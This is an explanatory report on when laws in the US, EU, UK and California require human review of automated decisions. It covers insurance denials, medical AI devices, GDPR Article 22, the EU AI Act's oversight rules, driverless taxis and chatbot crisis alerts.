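Most of these states prohibit insurers from refusing care solely on the basis of AI, whereas Texas prohibits an automated system from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Suppose software recommends refusing a back operation, and a physician employed by the insurer reviews the recommendation and agrees. In most of these states the refusal is lawful if her review was genuine, but the Texas rule could prohibit the recommendation itself. Georgia's SB 544 explicitly lets AI take part in the decision, provided a licensed provider reviews and approves any refusal. Arizona's HB 2175 requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial personally, without relying solely on a recommendation from any source. Its final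 version does not mention AI, and the requirement applies to a junior colleague's advice as well as a program's.

Requiring a professional's sign-off only for refusals helps patients, because software can approve a routine request in seconds. It also makes a refusal slightly more expensive than an approval, because the insurer must pay a reviewer. That probably won't change many decisions about costly treatments, where refusing saves the insurer far more than the reviewer costs, but it may matter more for cheap tests and routine drugs.

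The federal government also uses AI in its own prior authorisation. Since January 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, has paid companies to review certain requests with AI in six states, under a programme called WISeR. The agency requires licensed clinicians to make the final decision when a request does not qualify. The company handling Washington state missed the 72-hour limit for decisions, according to Manatt Health. In June, the House Appropriations Committee voted to bar spending on the programme in the next fiscal year.

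### Device law

Licensing and insurance law impose duties on people and insurers. Device law works on the maker's incentives instead. A company may need the FDA's authorisation before it sells software that counts as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
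- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations.
- It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

A program that suggests a blood-pressure drug to a doctor may qualify if it shows her the guideline it applied and the kidney results it used, because she can then check its reasoning. If it returns only a score from a model she can't inspect, she has to trust or ignore the score, and the program probably doesn't qualify.

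In its guidance on these conditions, revised in January 2026, the FDA advises makers to describe in plain language what information the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in testing. The FDA previously expected exempt software to offer clinicians several options. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for emergencies still fits the exemption poorly, because clinicians who must act quickly don't have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

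The exemption covers only software that makes recommendations to health professionals, so patient-facing software falls outside it. Congress assumed that users would have the training to judge the basis for a recommendation. Shekar and colleagues' experiment suggests that this would be a poor assumption about patients. A company can still sell software that advises patients, but the software may need FDA review if it is meant to diagnose or treat them. General information and wellness advice usually attract less regulation.

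Companies can save the cost of an FDA review by placing a clinician between the software and the patient, so the exemption encourages them to do so. The clinician must be able to check the software's reasoning, but the exemption does not require her to approve anything and cannot ensure that she checks.

A company that accepts FDA review can give its software more freedom. In June 2026 UpDoc announced clearance for a product that talks directly to patients between appointments and adjusts their medication doses within a range their clinician has approved in advance. The range limits how large an error can be, but the clinician does not see each new dose before the patient takes it. Manatt Health describes the clearance as the first for patient-facing software built on a large language model.

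### Devices that give a result on their own

Because the exemption excludes image analysis, software that reads scans to diagnose disease generally needs the FDA's authorisation, which specifies how the product may be used. Most of these products assist a radiologist, who still writes the report. For mammograms, separate federal quality rules require a qualified physician to interpret the images. But device law allows the FDA to authorise software that produces a result without a specialist, and the agency first did so for diabetic eye disease.

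In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which tests for diabetic retinopathy and gives a result without a specialist first reading the images. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member in a primary care office photographs the patient's eyes, and the software checks whether the images are good enough. If it then finds more than mild disease, it recommends seeing an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends another test in 12 months.

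Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested an autonomous AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, 2018). Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. It detected 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

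This arrangement is the reverse of the one in insurance. A specialist sees patients who test positive and can correct a false alarm before treating anyone, but no specialist reviews a negative result, and the patient isn't tested again for a year. The lack of review is easier to defend for diabetic retinopathy than for many other diseases, because the disease usually progresses slowly and the next annual test may catch it. The alternative is also often no test at all, since many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations.

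England uses a similar arrangement for skin cancer, where a missed case is more dangerous. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses magnified photographs of skin lesions from patients referred for suspected cancer. At Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, it can clear a lesion as benign without a dermatologist reading the images. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the National Health Service on treatments and technology, recommended using DERM for three years while hospitals gather more evidence. The FDA has been more cautious. In January 2024 it authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device, as an aid for physicians who had already found a lesion suspicious, and not as the sole basis for a diagnosis.

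### California's new law on clinical AI

California came close to a general sign-off requirement in 2026. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, a bill on software that helps with clinical decisions. Hospitals, insurers and technology companies opposed it, though many were willing to drop their opposition if the legislature amended it. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) collects the bill's successive versions, which show how much its central duty changed.

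An early version would have required hospitals and clinics to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on the software's output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when "reviewing and approving" a decision based on it. A later version required the professional only to retain the ability to exercise such judgment. The legislature then dropped both the ban on decisions based solely on software and the words "reviewing and approving".

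California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026. As a non-urgent statute, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), imposes two main duties. Health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider can use independent judgment whenever software informs a patient's care. They also may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

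Suppose a hospital's software warns that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and suggests antibiotics. The early version would have required a professional to review and approve a decision based on that output. The enacted law requires the hospital to leave the doctor free to disagree, and it bars the hospital from letting the software order the drugs by itself. The doctor must still sign the order, but mainly because prescribing requires a license. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents the law under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call". The law does give doctors that power, but it does not require them to use it attentively.

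The California law may cause problems for autonomous devices because it has no express exception for FDA-authorised products. Colorado exempted such devices when it rewrote its broader AI law in May 2026. A California clinic that relies on autonomous eye screening could have a problem if reading a retinal photograph counts as a function reserved to licensed people, but probably not if the result counts as a test that the clinic's physician orders and then acts on. The statute leaves that question to the licensing boards and the courts.

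Its duties also apply only to facilities, clinics and physicians' offices, so they don't cover companies that sell AI services directly to patients at home. AB 1979 applies California's medical privacy rules to health chatbots, but expressly for privacy purposes only. Companies that sell directly to patients must still obey the ban on practising medicine without a licence.

Newsom vetoed two related bills on the same day. One of them, SB 903, would have required a licensed professional to review and approve any triage or screening that AI performed in psychotherapy services, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Software could have scored a depression questionnaire, but a professional would have had to interpret the score. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) shows that the bill had passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1. Newsom considered its restrictions too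 broad and objected in particular to requiring direct approval of routine screening results. He had a practical point, since clinics use these questionnaires in large numbers and most of the results are unremarkable. But a tool that wrongly reassures a suicidal patient would also produce an unremarkable score, and that error can do serious harm.

The other vetoed bill, AB 2575, would have protected clinicians from retaliation when they override clinical software. Newsom objected that it would make the state's Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out that California now requires clinicians to keep their own judgment, but these bills gave them no new protection when they use it to overrule a system their employer has bought.

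### The rules by service

The table applies these rules to six common services. State laws differ, so each entry gives the usual position and the main exceptions as of December 2026.

| Service | Is sign-off required? | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| General health information | No | California's AB 489 forbids implying a licence. Its AB 3030 requires a disclaimer on AI-written clinical messages from clinics, unless a licensed provider has reviewed them. |
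| Triage | Sometimes | Licensing law requires a professional where the assessment is a licensed act. Patient-facing tools may need FDA authorisation. California's governor vetoed an approval rule for AI triage in psychotherapy. |
| Therapy chat | Depends on the state; in some, approval does not make it lawful | Illinois, Colorado and Maine bar licensed professionals from letting AI conduct therapeutic conversations. Nevada bans AI from providing professional mental health care. Utah requires disclosure. |
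| Prescribing | Yes, with narrow exceptions | State licensing law and federal drug law require a licensed prescriber. Utah can waive its own rules for a pilot, and UpDoc's software may adjust doses within a clinician's limits. |
| Image reading | Usually | The FDA's authorisation sets the permitted use, and a physician must interpret mammograms. Autonomous diabetic eye screening needs no specialist's reading. |
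| Insurance denial | Yes, in Medicare Advantage and a growing number of states | Medicare rules and state laws such as California's SB 1120 require a professional to review refusals. Approvals usually need no reviewer. |

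## When do decisions based on personal data need a human?

Handling personal data does not by itself require human sign-off. A budgeting app may sort a customer's bank transactions, and a fitness app may turn a user's heart rate into a training plan, without a person approving the result. The companies behind these apps still need a lawful reason to use the data, and they must keep it secure and explain what they do with it.

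A human is needed when software uses personal data to make an important decision about someone. The EU's rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and replaced Article 15 of the 1995 directive. The United Kingdom, California and Colorado have since written their own rules. All four allow companies to automate many decisions, but they differ in which decisions they cover and whether the human is involved before or after the decision.

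### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, reproduced on GDPR.eu, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A cancelled contract or a refused benefit has a legal effect. The preamble's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A film recommendation is not nearly significant enough to qualify. Companies have to judge less clear cases for themselves, such as personalised prices. A few euros more on a train ticket would hardly count, but a quote so high that it prevents someone from getting home insurance might.

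The restriction applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. If a person with authority considers the case before the decision takes effect, the restriction does not apply, and the company may use the software's recommendation as it likes. Clicking to approve the recommendation without considering the case does not count.

Although the article describes a right, companies cannot wait for someone to invoke it. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains it as a prohibition in principle, which protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. A company that wants to decide by software alone therefore needs one of three exceptions before it starts:

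- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights and interests.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. A shop that ships thousands of orders an hour can argue that no staff could check each payment for fraud in time. A lender with 30 applications a day has a weaker case, because an employee could read them all. National laws under the second exception tend to be narrow. Germany, for example, lets an insurer settle a claim automatically if it grants what the customer asked for. Consent counts only if the person could have refused without losing out, so it may be invalid if the company offers no other way to apply.

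A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* notes that a statute authorising the decision must itself contain suitable safeguards, which may include human intervention.

This reviewer looks at a case only after the decision, and only if the person affected asks. The article thus lets companies choose between having a person review every case beforehand and having one review cases on request afterwards, which costs far less. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 applications, its software declines 800, and one in 20 of the people declined asks for a human review. The insurer then needs 40 reviews instead of 10,000. The other 760 people declined get no review, including anyone who was declined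 by mistake and did not realise it.

The GDPR has a stricter rule for solely automated decisions based on health data. It treats health data as a special category, together with genetic data, biometric data used for identification, and data about matters such as ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. A company may base a solely automated decision on such data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law in the substantial public interest allows it, and it must also have suitable safeguards in place. Needing the decision for a contract is not enough. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive fact are also sensitive, so an insurer that infers a pregnancy from shopping receipts is probably using health data.

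### When a score is the decision

Many companies that use personal data sell scores to banks, landlords or insurers and leave the decisions to them. Until December 2023, these companies could argue that Article 22 applied only to their customers.

The Court of Justice rejected that argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but it would not say how it weighted the data, and it said that its clients made the decisions. The German court that heard the dispute found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

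The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Its main argument was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's decision counted, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, which the bank couldn't give because it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency does know, but it would have no duty to explain because it would not have made a decision. Treating the score as a decision gives the agency that duty.

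A company's legal position therefore depends on what its customers do. For example, a firm might sell the same mortality score to two life insurers. One declines every applicant who scores below 400. The other has an underwriter, the employee who assesses applicants, weigh the score against a medical report, and she often departs from the score. The firm is probably making automated decisions about the first insurer's applicants but not the second's. The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning is not specific to loans.

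A score seller covered by the ruling needs its own exception. The contract exception is a poor fit, because the applicant wants a contract with the insurer and may never have heard of the seller. The seller could collect explicit consent through the insurer's application form, or rely on a national law if there is one. It must then also offer human intervention, which means employing someone who can examine and change a score. The alternative is to make sure that customers don't rely too heavily on the score. A seller can write this into its contracts and ask customers how often they depart from the score, but it cannot directly observe how they use it.

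The seller must also be able to explain how an automated decision was made. In February 2025 the Court ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the method to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The explanation helps anyone who asks for a human review, since it is hard to contest a score without knowing how it was calculated.

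### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a provision that such decisions "may" be made where one of the three exceptions applies. It also allowed an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The proposed wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft by the body in which member states' governments negotiate legislation.

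The second change matters more in practice. Under a strict reading of the current text, a lender that could hire people to read its applications can't call automation necessary. Business groups welcomed the proposal, which would have removed this obstacle. Their view has some merit, because people could make almost any decision if a company hired enough of them, so under the strict reading almost no company could use the exception.

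In *Beyond Simplification*, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new wording would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, so that automation would look normal and people would have to argue against it afterwards. EDRi also argues that the necessity test would become circular, because a company could design its service around automated decisions and then cite that design as proof that the service needs them. It names recruitment, credit and insurance among the areas where companies could plausibly do this.

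EDRi also fears that human intervention would become a formality. The Commission did not propose changing the right to human intervention or the stricter rule on sensitive data, so this objection is about the number of automated decisions. If that number rose sharply, companies would receive far more requests for review, and reviewers with little time or authority would change few decisions. That is a reasonable prediction, although companies can already give reviewers too little time or authority under the current text.

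The member states' compromise draft of 20 February 2026 deleted both the new wording of Article 22 and the recital that explained it, which would have left the article as it is, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A recital is a passage in a law's preamble that guides interpretation but cannot override the articles.

In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the second compromise, kept the prohibition with limited exceptions but restored part of the Commission's idea, a recital under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it. A draft the Council circulated in May again worded the article as a right and repeated the right to human intervention and the rule on sensitive data. Under this approach, a lender would have an additional argument in court but could not be sure it would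 succeed.

Critics of the GDPR have their own objection to this kind of compromise. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the Council's changes to the omnibus package shorten the statute and expand the recitals, which leaves more to the regulators whose strict readings prompted the reform.

EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission can negotiate the final text only after that, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The present Article 22 stays in force in the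 meantime, and a company that builds a service on the Commission's wording is relying on text that may never become law.

The data protection part of the package is easily confused with a separate part that has already become law. A law firm's note published by the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY) describes the data protection part as moving more slowly. The part that is now law amends the AI Act, the EU's product-safety law for AI, and does not change Article 22. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). Those duties include human oversight, and the high-risk list includes software that assesses the risk of life insurance applicants. The postponement gives insurers no extra time to comply with Article 22.

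### Britain: permission first, review on request

The UK has already done much of what the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D (EdLaw, *Automated individual decision-making*). The new articles have applied since 5 February 2026.

The new articles apply only to "significant decisions", which have legal or similarly significant effects, made without meaningful human involvement. An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make such a decision with ordinary personal data. It needs a lawful basis, as for any other use of personal data, but it cannot rely on the new basis of "recognised legitimate interests", which covers purposes such as preventing crime. A British lender can therefore refuse a loan using software alone, without having to show that automation was necessary.

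In return, the organisation must tell people about such decisions, let them comment on and contest them, and provide human intervention if asked. Human review therefore normally comes after the decision. The government can also define meaningful human involvement by regulation, so the definition may change without a new act of Parliament.

Britain still prohibits companies from using software alone to make significant decisions with health or other sensitive data, with two exceptions. One applies if the person has explicitly consented to that use of the data. The other applies if the decision is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law, and the use of the data also serves a substantial public interest that the law recognises.

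### California and Colorado

The two American states list the decisions they regulate instead of applying a general test of significance, so a company first has to check whether its service is on the list.

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy act, issued California's rules. They apply to for-profit businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as having annual revenue above about $26.6 million or dealing in the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions in housing, education, employment, healthcare, lending and some other financial services. An early draft also included insurance, but the agency removed it before adopting the rules.

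In California, a covered business must explain its automated decision-making technology to people before using it on them and let them opt out. Anyone who opts out must get a decision some other way, which in practice means from a person. The business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Most businesses will probably prefer the appeal, because they can then run every case through one automated process. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to meet these duties.

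Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, postponed it before it took effect, and rewrote it in May 2026. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. This test is wider than those in Europe, Britain and California, where a company can exempt a decision from the rules by putting a person in charge of it. Colorado's law still applies when a loan officer makes the decision but relies on a score.

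If the decision goes against the consumer, the company has 30 days to describe it and the technology's role. The consumer can correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review, but the company has to provide that review only as far as is commercially reasonable. A small lender might claim that reviewing a refused $300 loan would cost more than the loan could earn. The state's attorney general enforces the law, so a consumer who is denied a review can complain but can't sue under it.

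| | Who is covered | Which decisions | When a person comes in | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Organisations in the EU, and others that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision, or on request afterwards if an exception applies | In force since May 2018; amendment under negotiation |
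| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Organisations covered by the UK GDPR | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | On request afterwards; tighter limits for sensitive data | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California | For-profit businesses above size or data thresholds | Automated decisions on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare | Before, if the consumer opts out; afterwards, if the business offers an appeal instead | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
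| Colorado | Companies that use the technology for listed decisions; developers have separate duties | Decisions the technology materially influences, including on insurance | On request after an adverse outcome, where commercially reasonable | From 1 January 2027 |

### One refusal under four laws

Suppose a 42-year-old man applies for life insurance through an app. He answers questions about his health and lets the app collect his pharmacy records. He has never taken insulin, but the records include an insulin entry that belongs to another customer with the same name. The model therefore estimates a high risk of early death, and the app declines him within a minute, without any employee of the insurer seeing the case.

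In the EU, the refusal is solely automated and almost certainly significant, since he can't protect his family without cover and other insurers may ask whether anyone has turned him down. Because the decision rests on health data, the insurer needs his explicit consent or a national law in the substantial public interest. Showing that automation was necessary for the contract would not be enough, so the Commission's looser test of necessity would do little for this insurer even if it became law. If the insurer relies on consent, it would be wise to offer a human underwriter to applicants who refuse the automated route, so that the consent is real. The man can then demand a review and explain that the insulin isn't his. If an outside firm supplied the risk score and the insurer nearly always follows it, he may also have a claim against that firm under the SCHUFA ruling.

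The rules are looser for the British insurer. UK data protection law recognises certain insurance purposes as a substantial public interest. An insurer that meets that condition, and can show that the decision was necessary for the contract, may use software alone to decline the applicant without his explicit consent. It must tell him about the decision and provide a human review if he asks for one. If the app had declined him because his job was dangerous, and had used no sensitive data, the insurer would not have needed to show that the decision was necessary, whereas an EU insurer would still need one of the three exceptions.

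California's new rules give the rejected insurance applicant no rights, because insurance is not on their list of covered decisions. An older state insurance law entitles him to the specific reasons for the refusal and lets him ask for corrections to wrong information. That may be enough to uncover the mistaken entry, but the law does not require a human to reconsider his application. If the same company had used the same records to refuse him a loan, he would have had a right to opt out or to appeal to a human.

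Colorado's law does list insurance, so from January 2027 he could in principle correct the pharmacy record and ask for a human review. But a 2021 state law requires life insurers to test their algorithms and data for unfair discrimination, and the 2024 version of the AI law exempted insurers subject to that requirement from most of its duties. If the rewritten law keeps that exemption, he would have to rely on the insurance regulator's checks on the model as a whole, which would be unlikely to catch an error in one man's record.

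## When do AI safety products need a human decision?

A life insurer can let an application wait a day for an underwriter, but products that protect people from physical harm often have much less time. If a child runs in front of a driverless taxi, the software must brake within a fraction of a second, which is too fast for a person to approve. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face to a list of banned fans, a steward can compare the two photographs before turning the visitor away. Some products face both kinds of decision. A chat service has to reply to a suicidal teenager at once, but its staff may have time to consider whether to contact her parents.

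### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight in Article 14. It applies to high-risk systems, which include software for law enforcement, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices. Whereas Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person took part in a decision, Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the system must enable an overseer to do:

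- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

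None of this requires the overseer to approve each output. If software adjusts the pressure in a city's gas network thousands of times a day, the network's operator can comply by having an engineer watch the system, as long as she can recognise a fault and shut the software off safely. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a slower and more dangerous decision might still need her approval.

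The engineer could have all these powers and never use them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) covers ways authorities might check compliance, from checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that the gas network has a stop button, but someone would have to simulate a fault during the engineer's night shift to find out whether she would press it in time.

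Article 14 does require approval for one kind of output, matches from remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences.

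The word "separately" is important. If two reviewers each miss one wrong match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. But two stewards looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to make the same mistake, and the second check helps even less if the second steward already knows what the first decided.

EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities from the two-person rule where they consider it disproportionate. These authorities can do the most harm with a wrong match, since they can arrest or deport people. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, they still may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the software's match, but one officer's review could satisfy that requirement.

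Because of the July 2026 postponement, these duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as those for policing and credit. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

### Driverless taxis and their remote staff

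Waymo's driverless taxis can't wait for a person to approve each manoeuvre. Waymo (2026) gives the median delay between a car and its remote staff as about 150 milliseconds each way for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Sending a picture abroad and getting an answer back would therefore take about half a second, even if the person needed no time to think. A car on a freeway at 65 miles an hour would travel about 15 metres in that time. Waymo also has far too few remote staff to approve every manoeuvre. In February 2026 it had about 70 on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

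When the software can't handle a situation, an agent can give it information or suggest a different route. California calls this person a remote assistant, as distinct from a remote driver, who steers or brakes from a distance in real time. Waymo says its agents do not drive the cars. Only its US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

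A human reviewer can usually overrule software, but in remote assistance for driverless cars, the software may be able to overrule the human. US Senator Ed Markey asked seven driverless vehicle companies about their remote staff, and all of them claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Ignoring the advice is sensible when the car's sensors detect a cyclist whom the remote worker cannot see. But Markey's office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on the companies' claim. If the software does follow bad advice, a remote worker who misreads a video image can cause a crash.

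Escalation also works poorly when many cars need help at once. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When a single car needs help, stopping is usually the cautious choice, but hundreds of stopped cars can block an ambulance. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and remote assistants must be able to immobilise a car or bring it to a controlled stop.

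### What regulators require instead of approval

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves an autonomous vehicle service as a whole. A company must test with a safety driver in the car, and then without one, before it can apply to operate commercially. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets the minimum for each testing phase at 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

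Once the cars are in service, the company must report crashes, system failures, miles driven and cars that get stuck in traffic. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Police officers can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the rules set no penalty for it.

Keeping a person in the driver's seat would not necessarily be safer. Many ordinary cars have partial automation that steers and brakes while the driver stays ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, warns that the monotony of supervising such a system wears down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

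There is strong evidence that driverless taxis are safer than human drivers on city streets. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent. Waymo calculated these figures itself, though it uses crash reports that federal law requires and publishes the data. It adjusted the human injury rate upward because people do not report every crash to the police.

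IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion after examining about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they did not publish how far their cars had driven without a driver. A regulator that approves a whole service and then monitors its results needs driverless mileage from every company.

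### California's freeway restriction

Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure is weak evidence of how safe its cars are there. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, a freeway south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways.

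The DMV called these operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. Waymo had also recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to correct the problem. Crash statistics would not have revealed the danger, because a car that drives past a road crew without hitting anyone isn't counted as a crash.

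The restriction was much narrower than the DMV's earlier remedies. Until April 2026, the department could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. So after a series of disruptive incidents in 2023 involving Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. Weeks later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had struck her, and the DMV withdrew the company's driverless permit, which Cruise never got back. The new rules allow the department to restrict particular roads, hours, weather conditions or fleet sizes, so in November it was able to close the freeways to Waymo and leave the city service running.

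Withdrawing permission can affect a whole fleet at once, which suits a fault that every car may share. Waymo itself stopped freeway rides in all five US operating areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). But a regulator can act only after noticing a pattern, and six days passed between the Route 101 incident and the order. Giving permission back is also risky. This was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), so the first round of corrections had not solved the problem. The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that its new corrections work, and it will have to judge that largely from data the company submits.

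### Alerts about suicide and violence

Chat software has to respond immediately, but the most serious step can often wait a little. If a user writes that she wants to die, the software can show her a crisis line within seconds. Nobody needs to approve that, since showing it to someone who is safe does little harm. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) describes such a system, in which a small AI model scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and triggers a banner with sources of help.

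Alerting another person about a user is hard to take back. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a human review before such alerts. When ChatGPT's systems detect that a teenager with a linked parent account may be at risk of self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. The company accepts that some alerts will be false alarms and considers that better than staying silent.

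According to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), human reviewers at OpenAI examine conversations that involve threats against others, and the company may refer a case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At that time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. By contrast, *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reports that Facebook's reviewers assessed posts that software had flagged for suicide risk, and that the company worked with emergency services on more than 100 welfare checks in one month.

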